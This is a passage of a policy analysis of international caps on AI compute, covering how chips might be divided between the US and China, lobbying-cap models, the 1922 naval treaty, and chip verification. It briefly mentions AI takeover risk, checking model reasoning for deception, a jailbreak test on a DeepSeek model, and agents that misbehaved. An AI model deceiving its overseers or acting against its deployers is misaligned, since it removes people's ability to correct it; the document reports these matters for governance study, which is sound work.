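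Algorithms would also accumulate under Plan A, since companies publish the methods they discover and the participating countries ban those they consider too dangerous. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods almost at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each would have a reason to start one first if it suspected that another was about to. Plan A relies on the threat that rivals would destroy a cheater's chips before its advantage became decisive.

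How much the overhang matters depends on what would have happened without an agreement. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to cause extinction anyway, making it faster adds little danger. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could make the world much less safe.

Researchers would also learn about safety while the agreement lasted. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. Labs that paused for three years would start the takeoff period with twice as much safety knowledge as labs that raced through it in 18 months would have at the end. By this measure, the labs that paused would be better prepared at every stage, even if they then finished in a few weeks. But the model assumes that lessons from today's systems carry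 over to later ones. It also treats speed as harmful only because it leaves less time to learn, while in reality a very fast takeoff would also give people little chance to notice and correct mistakes.

### Limiting hardware first

Freezing hardware first, as Davidson proposes, would leave fewer chips ready for use if the agreement failed, but better algorithms could still create an overhang. If algorithms improved threefold a year, after a little over four years developers could use the frozen stock to train models that would once have needed 100 times as many chips. Governments would therefore have to slow research as well. Davidson suggests favoring methods that work well only at large scale, or only on the approved projects' specialized hardware, so that the research doesn't help secret projects.

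*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, defends letting compute grow, mainly because safer methods are often less efficient. A model that reasons in readable text may need more compute, but its developers can check its reasoning for signs of deception. With plenty of chips, countries could ban models with unreadable reasoning and still get capable AI, whereas under a hardware freeze they would have to accept weaker models or riskier methods. Davidson concedes this, but adds that researchers will eventually have to learn how to make the unreadable models safe too.

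The co-author accepts that the extra chips could make a failed agreement more dangerous than no agreement, and cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. Even so, the co-author's personal guess is that the chance of a very good future is 95% if countries carry out Plan A well for a decade, compared with 50% under simple, harsh compute caps and 20% with no slowdown. The simple caps do worse partly because they also restrict safety research.

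With an even chance of failure, Davidson's order seems the safer way to start. This is especially true if better algorithms require large experiments, because a hardware freeze would then slow software progress without much policing of research. If most improvements come from better data instead, the freeze would delay progress less, and Plan A's controls on software would matter more.

A freeze delays superintelligence most if it begins before AI can do much of the research, but safety researchers would then spend the extra years studying weaker systems. The co-author compares this to a long pause before the transformer was invented. Researchers would have had to discard much of what they had learned about safety once the new design arrived.

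## How a limit would be divided between rivals

Before the United States and China could freeze their chip stocks, or let them grow at an agreed pace, they would have to settle how many chips each may have. Almost any division favors one of them, and each would compare its share with what it expects to have without an agreement.

### Five rules applied to the United States and China

The simplest rules are equal totals, current shares, shares by population, a fixed ratio and equal growth rates. Epoch AI puts the United States' share at 72% and China's at 10%, which would be roughly 14.4 million and 2 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The table shows how four of the rules would divide the combined 16.4 million, in millions of H100-equivalents.

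| Rule | United States | China | US total ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current shares | 14.4 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
| Equal totals | 8.2 | 8.2 | 1 |
| Population | 3.2 | 13.2 | 0.25 |
| Fixed ratio of 10 to 1 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 10 |

If both countries were limited to equal totals, American companies would have to scrap or hand over 6.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Google owns. China has 1.4 billion people, according to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, about four times the American population. If limits were proportional to population, the United States would lose more than three-quarters of its computing power. The 10-to-1 ratio would reduce China's computing power by a quarter.

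Negotiators could avoid scrapping chips by setting an equal ceiling at the American level and letting China grow toward it. China would need another 12.4 million H100-equivalents to reach that ceiling, which would take 14 years at Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 a year. The right to own more chips is therefore worth little to China as long as export controls hold and Chinese factories remain far behind.

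Allowing both countries the same growth rate has a similar problem, because it could increase the American lead. If both doubled their stock every year for three years, the United States would have 115 million H100-equivalents and China 16 million. The ratio would be unchanged, but the gap would have grown from 12 million to 99 million. China might not manage to double its stock, since Huawei's output would add only 44% in the first year.

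Letting both countries add the same amount each year would favor China instead. If each added a million H100-equivalents a year, after five years the United States would have 19.4 million and China 7 million, and the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would fall from 7.2 to 2.8. Wenger's proposed limit on new gigawatts would have much the same effect if both countries received the same allowance.

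Even current shares depend on what the negotiators count. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, gives China 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only about 10% of the computing power. In *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026), a Chinese engineer quoted by the state newspaper Global Times puts China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%. Those figures appear to include ordinary computing as well as AI. If China persuaded the United States to use them, the current-shares rule would give China 5.1 million H100-equivalents instead of 2 million.

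American estimates vary too. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, puts the American advantage at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. It notes that the Trump administration estimated Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Nobody knows precisely how many chips smugglers have brought into China.

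The starting date also affects how a limit would be divided. 何 reports that American buyers took 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, so a later date would probably give the United States a larger share. If governments announced the date in advance, companies in both countries would rush to install chips before it.

People who can't agree on the best solution often settle on an obvious one, such as splitting a bill equally, but none of the rules here is obvious in that way. China could defend a population rule as fair to individuals, and the United States could defend current shares as fair to those who paid for the chips, but neither would persuade the other. Negotiators would probably have to combine several rules into a compromise, which takes time.

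### Plan A's changing shares

Plan A changes the shares gradually while the total grows. Tom Davidson gives the figures in Forethought's critique of the plan:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

Under Plan A, the American share falls by more than half, but the world's stock of compute grows about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040. The United States would therefore end up with more than 4,000 times as much compute as before, and China with 25,000 times as much. This growth makes Plan A easier to negotiate than a freeze, under which China could gain a chip only if someone else lost one. It also makes Plan A more dangerous if it collapses.

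Davidson worries that these shares would strengthen China if the deal failed. The United States would go from having 10 times as much compute as China to having 1.75 times as much. If the speed of research rises with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, the United States could do research 3.2 times as fast as China before the deal but only 1.3 times as fast in 2040. Plan A also makes companies publish their algorithms, so the United States would also have lost its software lead. With the two countries nearly equal, it would have less time to respond to a Chinese breakout. Davidson thinks China could plausibly win, since it is stronger in manufacturing, and fears that this would lead to a single global dictator.

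He still calls the objection "far from decisive", because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination. He would like to see versions of the plan that keep the balance closer to today's.

The plan gives the United States some protection. Each country keeps a reserve of chips in storage, in proportion to its share before the deal. If the two countries destroyed each other's data centers after a violation, the reserves would restore the 10 to 1 ratio. But this gives China a reason not to destroy data centers in response to an American violation, since it would lose the improved position the deal gave it.

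Countries other than the United States and China gain the most, with their share nearly quadrupling. The US government has already tried to set quotas for them on its own. The Biden administration's export framework of January 2025 capped the computing power that most countries could buy, according to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank (CNAS (2025)), but the government has since withdrawn it. After seeing one president impose a quota and the next remove it, these countries would probably want their share under Plan A written into a treaty.

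### The case for keeping an American lead

Some Americans would object to any rule that narrows their country's lead over China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead because China's government could use powerful AI to automate repression at home and gain a military advantage abroad. American models are now at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic thinks the United States could extend this lead to 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off Chinese developers' access to American chips in foreign data centers, and preventing them from training on the output of American models.

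The paper also argues that if Chinese companies are close behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts, but says they work best when the United States has a large advantage. This fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

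As evidence that the leader's identity matters, the paper reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a US government test using a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results concern misuse by customers and are less relevant to whether a developer could control a superintelligence. American developers have had trouble with control too. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations about misbehaving agents. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because the restrictions it recommends would weaken its Chinese competitors.

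A lead could also let the United States slow down without an agreement. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper for Forethought, Parrack (2026) suggests limiting the compute that American labs spend on research while they continue to serve customers. Parrack puts the national compute advantage at 9 to 1 and estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If the American lab used only twice as much research compute as the Chinese lab, the same relationship between compute and speed would still make its research about 1.4 times as fast.

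If China put half its compute into research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China, which it could use for safety, security and customers. But the plan fails if China can steal the results, and Parrack says American labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state.

In August 2025, Representative John Moolenaar proposed limiting China's total AI compute to 10% of the American total, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025). AI Frontiers explains that Washington would then allow chip exports only while the American advantage was at least 10 to 1. The magazine's commentary recommends a ratio of 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow more sales.

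Moolenaar's limit would block all exports today by the 7.2-to-1 count but allow some by the highest estimate in AI Frontiers. The administration's January 2026 rules are much looser. They let Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200 chips as American customers do, possibly as many as 2 million. Since an H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, buying 2 million would double China's total of 2 million and, if the American total stayed the same, reduce the ratio to 3.6 to 1.

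The United States can impose an export ratio without China's consent, but a cap that also covers Chinese-made chips requires China's agreement. China has little reason to accept permanent inferiority. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute, measured by power use, will rise from about 11% now to 15% in 2031. Its assumptions for other countries leave about 69% for the United States, or 4.6 times China's share. If Chinese leaders believe this forecast, a permanent ratio of 10 to 1 would leave China much worse off than no agreement.

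American officials could conclude instead that waiting favors the United States. The country is getting a growing share of new chips, and Anthropic cites an analysis that expects Huawei's output, as a share of Nvidia's, to fall from 4% in 2026 to 2% in 2027. If each government expects its position to improve, no fixed ratio will satisfy both. A temporary ratio might, since China could accept a few years of inferiority more easily than permanent inferiority, and the United States would keep its lead during the years it considers most dangerous.

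A permanent 10-to-1 ratio might not qualify as a balanced cap. It would let the United States do research about three times as fast as China, and that advantage could decide the race if a small lead grows quickly once AI does the research. By accepting the ratio, China would then be conceding the contest it most wants to avoid losing.

### Why a loose cap can raise spending

Even an equal cap can make competition worse. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), the economists Che and Gale studied two lobbyists competing for a prize such as a government contract. Whoever spends more wins, and neither gets any money back. This is called an all-pay auction, and it resembles a winner-takes-all race. Che and Gale found that a cap on lobbying can raise total spending, and they suggest that a cap on research and development spending could do the same and bring an innovation sooner.

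Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the stronger side and 60 to the weaker. The weaker side never spends more than 60, so the stronger side can always secure the prize by spending that much. This discourages the weaker side, which spends nothing 40% of the time. Otherwise both sides choose an amount at random between 0 and 60, because a rival could beat any predictable amount by spending slightly more. The stronger side spends 30 on average and the weaker side 18. With V for the stronger side's prize and v for the weaker side's, the total is

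expected spending = v × (V + v) ÷ 2V = 60 × 160 ÷ 200 = 48

Now suppose neither side may spend more than 28. The stronger side can no longer outbid a rival that spends the full 28. If both spend 28, each has an even chance of winning, and the weaker side expects to gain 30 − 28 = 2. It would lose for certain if it spent less, so it always spends the full 28. So does the stronger side, and the total rises to 56. With a cap of 20, both sides again spend the maximum, but the total is only 40.

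In this example, a cap between 24 and 30 raises total spending, and a cap below 24 reduces it. A cap between 30 and 60 does not change expected total spending. The table also shows each side's chance of winning and expected net gain, along with a case of unequal caps calculated from the same model.

| Cap | Total spending | Stronger side's chance of winning | Stronger side's net gain | Weaker side's net gain |
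|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 70% | 40 | 0 |
| 28 each | 56 | 50% | 22 | 2 |
| 20 each | 40 | 50% | 30 | 10 |
| 5 each | 10 | 50% | 45 | 25 |
| 28 for the stronger side, 20 for the weaker | 19 | 97% | 80 | 0 |

The stronger side prefers no cap at all to an equal cap of 20, even though the cap saves it money, because it loses its better odds. It gains from an equal cap only below 10. Unequal caps of 28 and 20 cut total spending to 19, less than half of what an equal cap of 20 allows, but the weaker side gains nothing, so it has no reason to sign. If the United States is the stronger side, an equal cap must therefore be very tight to win its consent, and an unequal one must come with something else that China wants. (The model leaves out the shared danger of catastrophe, which would give both sides another reason to accept a cap.)

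The result also depends on the cap being impossible to exceed. Kaplan and Wettstein point out in their 2006 comment, *Caps on Political Lobbying*, that contestants often get around caps or simply pay the fine. The University of Oregon, for example, could not offer recruits more money, so it spent $3 million on a football locker room. Suppose every dollar above a cap of 20 costs a contestant two dollars, whether in fines or in less efficient spending. The weaker side's highest possible bid falls from 60 to 40, because a bid of 40 now costs 20 + 2 × 20 = 60. Bids fall, but the total cost to both sides is still 48, and the side willing to bear the higher cost still wins.

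Che and Gale (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, replied that total costs can still rise if the cap hampers the stronger side more. This could easily happen with compute. A ceiling slightly below the American level would restrict American companies and leave China, which has far fewer chips, unrestricted. China would then have a better chance of catching up and more reason to try. Both countries might put the extra effort into algorithms, which a chip count doesn't measure.

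Other work suggests that the paradox is less common than the first example implies. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine model a politician who favors one side and find that tightening a cap that already restricts spending always reduces the total. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* finds that a lower cap can raise spending in particular cases but always reduces expected spending.

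The paradox also disappears in this example if spending more improves a side's odds without guaranteeing a win. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Without a cap, the stronger side spends 23.4 and the weaker 14.1, for a total of 37.5. A cap of 20 on each side lowers the total to 34.6, and tighter caps lower it further. AI development is probably between the two versions, because more compute helps a lot but a rival with less can still win by luck. In either version, a cap well below what the rivals want to spend is safer than one that barely restricts them.

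### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rivals have accepted unequal limits before. In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed in Washington to limit their battleships and battlecruisers. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5 to 5 to 3.

The ratio roughly reflected current shares, and the negotiators argued about how to count them. The Americans included ships under construction, which gave Japan about 60% of the American total. Japanese naval experts preferred to count finished ships and demanded 70%, which they considered the minimum for defending Japan against an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation and knew that Japan would settle for 60%.

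Money was an important reason to settle. The navy took nearly a third of the Japanese government's budget in 1921, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for the huge fleet it had authorized in 1916. Japan also knew that the United States could outbuild it by far more than 5 to 3 if the race continued. In return for accepting the lower ratio, Japan got the United States and Britain to promise not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. An American fleet without strong bases nearby would have been much less dangerous to Japan.

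The treaty worked well for the ships it limited. The countries scrapped dozens of old and unfinished vessels and largely stopped building battleships for more than a decade. But it limited the size of cruisers, to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, but not their number, so the navies competed by building many of them close to that limit. Japan alone laid down twelve heavy cruisers between 1922 and 1928. The three largest navies failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and limited them, along with destroyers and submarines, at London in 1930.

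Many Japanese officers never accepted the lower ratio. After the London treaty, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had supported it and who died of his wounds the next year. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The unequal limit had lasted almost fifteen years, and resentment of the ratio helped end it.

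Fifteen years would be very useful for AI safety research. But Japan accepted 60% of the American total, and Moolenaar's ratio would give China only 10%. Plan A's 2040 shares of 35 and 20 are much closer to the naval ratio, with the smaller share 57% of the larger. Applying a ratio of 5 to 3 to today's chips would give the United States 10.3 million H100-equivalents and China 6.2 million, so American companies would lose more than a quarter of their computing power.

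The budget motive is also weaker today. Governments paid for warships that earned them nothing, whereas most data centers belong to companies that expect to profit from them. If AI investors suffered heavy losses, a cap would look more attractive to these companies, much as the treaty did to governments that could no longer afford their fleets. China might also want something like the promise about fortifications, such as access to foreign chips for medicine and industry in monitored data centers.

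### Dividing a country's share among companies

Each government would also have to divide its national share among companies. It could do this without its rival's approval, since the rival would mainly care about the total.

If permits went to whoever owns the chips today, Google would receive the most. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, including almost 4 million in chips it designed itself. OpenAI rents its chips, so it would receive few permits and depend entirely on cloud companies, some of which compete with it. If permits instead went to whoever uses the chips, OpenAI would receive enough for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, its capacity in 2025.

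The starting date matters even more for companies than for countries. By Epoch AI's estimates, a rule based on use at the end of 2024 would have given OpenAI less than a quarter of what it had a year later. Fast-growing developers would want the latest possible date, while companies that had stopped expanding would prefer an earlier one.

A company founded after that date would receive nothing under either rule. It could try to buy permits, but the owners might refuse to sell to a future competitor even at a high price. The European Union's emissions trading system deals with a similar problem by setting aside some permits for new entrants. A government could also take back 5% of all permits every year and auction them. If every government did this with the world's stock frozen at 20 million H100-equivalents, permits for one million would become available each year, more than twice what OpenAI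 used in 2024. An auction alone would favor the richest bidders, so the government might also have to limit how much each company could buy.

Making room for newcomers could intensify the race, though. In Che and Gale's model without a cap, only the two contestants who value the prize most spend anything. Suppose a third company values it at 57, just below the second company's 60. If all three spend the maximum under a cap of 18, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, and the third company expects to gain 57 ÷ 3 − 18 = 1. It therefore joins, and total spending rises to 54, from 48 without a cap. If only the first two could compete, the same cap would reduce spending to 36.

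Gan likewise finds that each extra lab makes a race more dangerous. A government that wants a slower race therefore has a safety reason to keep newcomers out of frontier research, but this would protect the profits of the companies already there. The government could reduce this conflict between safety and competition by issuing separate permits for research and for serving customers, and granting newcomers mainly the second kind. Someone would have to check which of the two each company was using its chips for.

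Companies could trade permits within a country without changing the balance between countries. If they could also trade across borders, American companies could buy up Chinese permits, or the reverse, and undo the division the governments had negotiated. Plan A's cap-and-trade system would need to ban cross-border trades, or at least limit how far they could shift each country's share.

Treating countries equally also doesn't make their projects equally powerful. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. At the end of 2025, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. A single project with all of them would have had more compute than OpenAI, which had 1.7 million, even though the United States had seven times as much compute as China overall. The United States could respond by pooling its own compute, but companies that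 divided up the work might break antitrust law. Negotiators could instead limit each country's largest project as well as its national total.

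## How compliance would be checked and how long it could last

Neither the United States nor China would limit its computing power without some way to check on the other. Each would want to know where the other's chips are and what they are being used for, and to detect any cheating early enough to respond. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The table compares its methods with those a limit on compute would need.

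| Step | Nuclear counterpart | State of the method for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Declare data centers | Declared reactors and material | Possible now |
| Track new chips | Accounting for uranium and plutonium | Possible now, but no shared registry exists |
| Inspect sites | Inspectors, seals and cameras | Possible now, but labor-intensive |
| Confirm chips' location remotely | No close counterpart | Prototype |
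| Check what chips are doing | Measurements inside plants | One to a few years of development |
| Find undeclared sites | Satellites and environmental samples | Works for large sites that nobody has tried to hide |

### Following a chip from the factory to the data center

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that large data centers, which governments could easily declare, hold about 99% of AI computing power. Sales records allow a partial check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has identified the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents it counts. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, considerably more than Kokotajlo's figure implies, though governments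 have sources that Epoch AI lacks.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Only a few companies make the chips and their memory, so inspectors could follow each chip from a handful of factories to the data center. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible for the next few years. Secret production is a greater risk with nuclear material, since several countries have built secret enrichment plants.

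*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that under US export rules, Nvidia is not responsible for what a reseller does with its chips unless it knows that the reseller plans to divert them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of serial numbers and owners. The registry would also allow random return requests, which give an owner 24 to 48 hours to ship a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If 1% of the registered chips have disappeared, 100 random requests have a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and 300 requests have a 95% chance, but this method cannot check chips that were never registered.

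Owners could also prove roughly where a chip is without moving it. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometers away. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a worldwide server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a House committee unanimously passed a bill that would require some form of location check on exported AI chips. The method is coarse, since an extra millisecond of delay adds 100 kilometers to the chip's possible distance. It also fails if someone extracts the key or takes control of the server, and it can't locate a chip in a warehouse or a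 shipping container.

Inspectors would still have to visit sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates site inspections as usable today, but says they are labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. According to the indictment, they used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing equipment, and one of them impersonated a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to read the equipment's labels and also check that it works.

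### Checking what the chips do

Counting chips doesn't show what they are used for. A chip training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions, and the chip's owner won't want a rival to read its code or copy its models. Nuclear inspectors have a simpler job because they can measure how enriched the uranium is.

In one approach, the operator would declare what its chips have done, and a device on the data center's outside connection would record a digital fingerprint of all traffic. Inspectors would then have a random sample of the declared tasks rerun and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to take such fingerprints for a whole cluster. The reruns need a computer that neither side can use to spy or cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, therefore calls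 for a data center that both sides have verified, along with special-purpose hardware in the data centers under inspection. It concludes that both could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology in Plan A would take one to two years. Kokotajlo expects the first equipment to cost less than $10 billion. He expects that equipment would later add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center, or $39 million to $390 million for a site like New Carlisle. The draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a system that operators could add to existing data centers without replacing their chips first.

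Until such systems work, Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors permanent physical access to the chips. If doubts remained, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off. Shutting the chips down would be secure but expensive, because they could no longer serve customers. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now.

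### Finding hidden data centers

Detection gets much harder as sites get smaller. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for searching satellite images that recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records don't help much with small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100-equivalents.

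Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilization, 10,000 could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and 100,000 could reach Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months. Aerial surveillance couldn't find a cluster just over MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so governments would have to rely on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

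In Iraq, IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and failed to discover a secret weapons program in the late 1980s. The agency then began to combine inspections with a much broader range of information about each country. It also takes environmental samples, because enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth. A data center leaves no comparable trace after its owner removes the chips.

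A few hidden chips wouldn't necessarily ruin an agreement. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that even if the United States carried out Plan A competently, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without leaving clear evidence. According to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading labs had before the deal. Astral Codex Ten reports that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes the project doesn't find or steal much better algorithms.

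### The objection that AI cannot be counted

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. Their paper, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, says that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, "with no inspectable change in inventory." What countries really compete over is computing time, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), talent and electricity, and the paper says that "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude wrote most of the part of the paper that contains this argument.)

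No inspector could certify that a country has only ten copies of a model, because anyone can copy the weights in minutes and hide them on a few disks. A limit on compute is easier to check because it counts chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing resources by their operations per second, their memory and the connections between them, and that only a small number of companies have large amounts of these resources. Inspectors can confirm that a country has no more than 10 million H100-equivalents without knowing what its models are used for.

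Dodge and Hochberg partly concede this. They call hardware the most visible input to AI and want the United States to deny it to China, including chips already in circulation. The United States couldn't enforce that without tracking chips. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use.

The other half of the objection is that China would cheat. Dodge and Hochberg argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China's companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also argue that current export controls are being evaded, citing servers that a group in Singapore allegedly obtained by lying about where they would be sent. Smuggling under American export controls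 is weak evidence about a treaty, because China's government now has no reason to help stop it. Versailles is a more serious precedent, because other countries knew about Germany's violations and did nothing to stop them.

### How long an agreement can hold

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much checking an agreement needs and how long the two sides would be willing to pay for it. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either side could secretly break out by resuming research beyond the agreed limit. The response window is the time the other side has to act before the breakout becomes decisive.

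The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, even though it is only six months behind. At first it gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work, but there is less left to learn as the gap closes. The leader's breakout is also assumed to take 12 months to become decisive.

Each government compares four outcomes. In Gan's main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each of them, a successful breakout 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. If one side discovers a breakout in time, it resumes its own research, and both end up with the 1.0 of an open race. To deter a breakout, inspectors must be likely enough to discover it within the window:

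monitoring needed = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ window = 0.383 ÷ window

If the window for catching a breakout is 12 months, deterring one requires monitoring that produces 0.032 findings a month, which gives about a one-in-three chance of catching it in time. Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from cooperating, but monitoring reduces that gain by 27 times the monthly rate of findings. Neither country will therefore accept monitoring that produces more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, monitoring can deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

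The window shrinks because compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same position but with more chips, so it catches up sooner. It needs 12 months if it breaks out immediately, 8.61 if it waits a year and 5.74 if it waits two. Catch-up time drops below 6.89 months in month 18.9, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than either side gains. The table shows how this date changes under other assumptions.

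| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Resuming research takes two months | 10.9 |
| A breakout by the leader also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |

Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and so more valuable. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the pause. After month 31.8, a breakout would take longer than the time left in the pause, so the leader would resume on schedule before the follower could catch up.

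The dates depend heavily on numbers that Gan chose. The payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and control over AI at another 4, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. Gan says no evidence guides the first two values. With the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win than resume. The leader's threat to resume is then not credible until safety research has made racing less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

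The model also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the paused leader. In the same example, a leader that did nothing for all 36 months would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top experts, in month 39.6. If all that matters is who reaches that level first, the follower gains nothing by breaking out.

Deterrence is also a weaker standard than most governments would probably want. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of breakouts would succeed, and the agreement works only because those odds aren't good enough to make a breakout worth trying. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start would take six times as much monitoring and cost each side 5.2, more than three times its gain from the agreement.

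### What a cap on compute would change

Gan's result applies to a pause in which companies keep adding chips. A cap on compute would slow the clock, and a freeze would stop it. If neither side's compute grew, before or during a breakout, Gan's equations imply that the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, however long the agreement had lasted. A breakout by the leader would need about 17 months instead of 12. Both are longer than the 13.8 months required when monitoring costs twice as much, so an agreement that could never hold with growing compute could hold under a freeze. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, and the pause were long enough, the limit would move from month 18.9 to about month 42. (Gan doesn't report these figures; they keep the other inputs of the main example.)

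A freeze also makes inspectors' work easier. If factories stop making AI chips, any new chip is evidence of a violation, and inspectors only have to find the chips that already exist. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a contributor to the plan accepts that a version limiting mainly compute would be easier to enforce than one limiting algorithms.

But the calculation assumes that capability research also stops. If a cap covered only chips, researchers could keep finding better algorithms. A secret project could use them to catch up faster, and the follower might even close the gap legally.

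### Why equal rivals have less time

Balancing the two sides' compute makes an agreement harder to police. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even if it learns nothing from the leader's work. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Each side would lose 2.3 to monitoring and gain only 1.5 from cooperating, so the agreement could not start.

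A compute freeze helps less here. It would lengthen the follower's catch-up time to only about 5.1 months, still short of the required 6.89. Cheaper monitoring would help more. At half the cost, a window of 3.45 months is enough, so an agreement between rivals with equal compute could start. With compute doubling every six months it would last about five months, but under a freeze it would not run out. (The figures for a freeze and for the five months again come from Gan's equations.)

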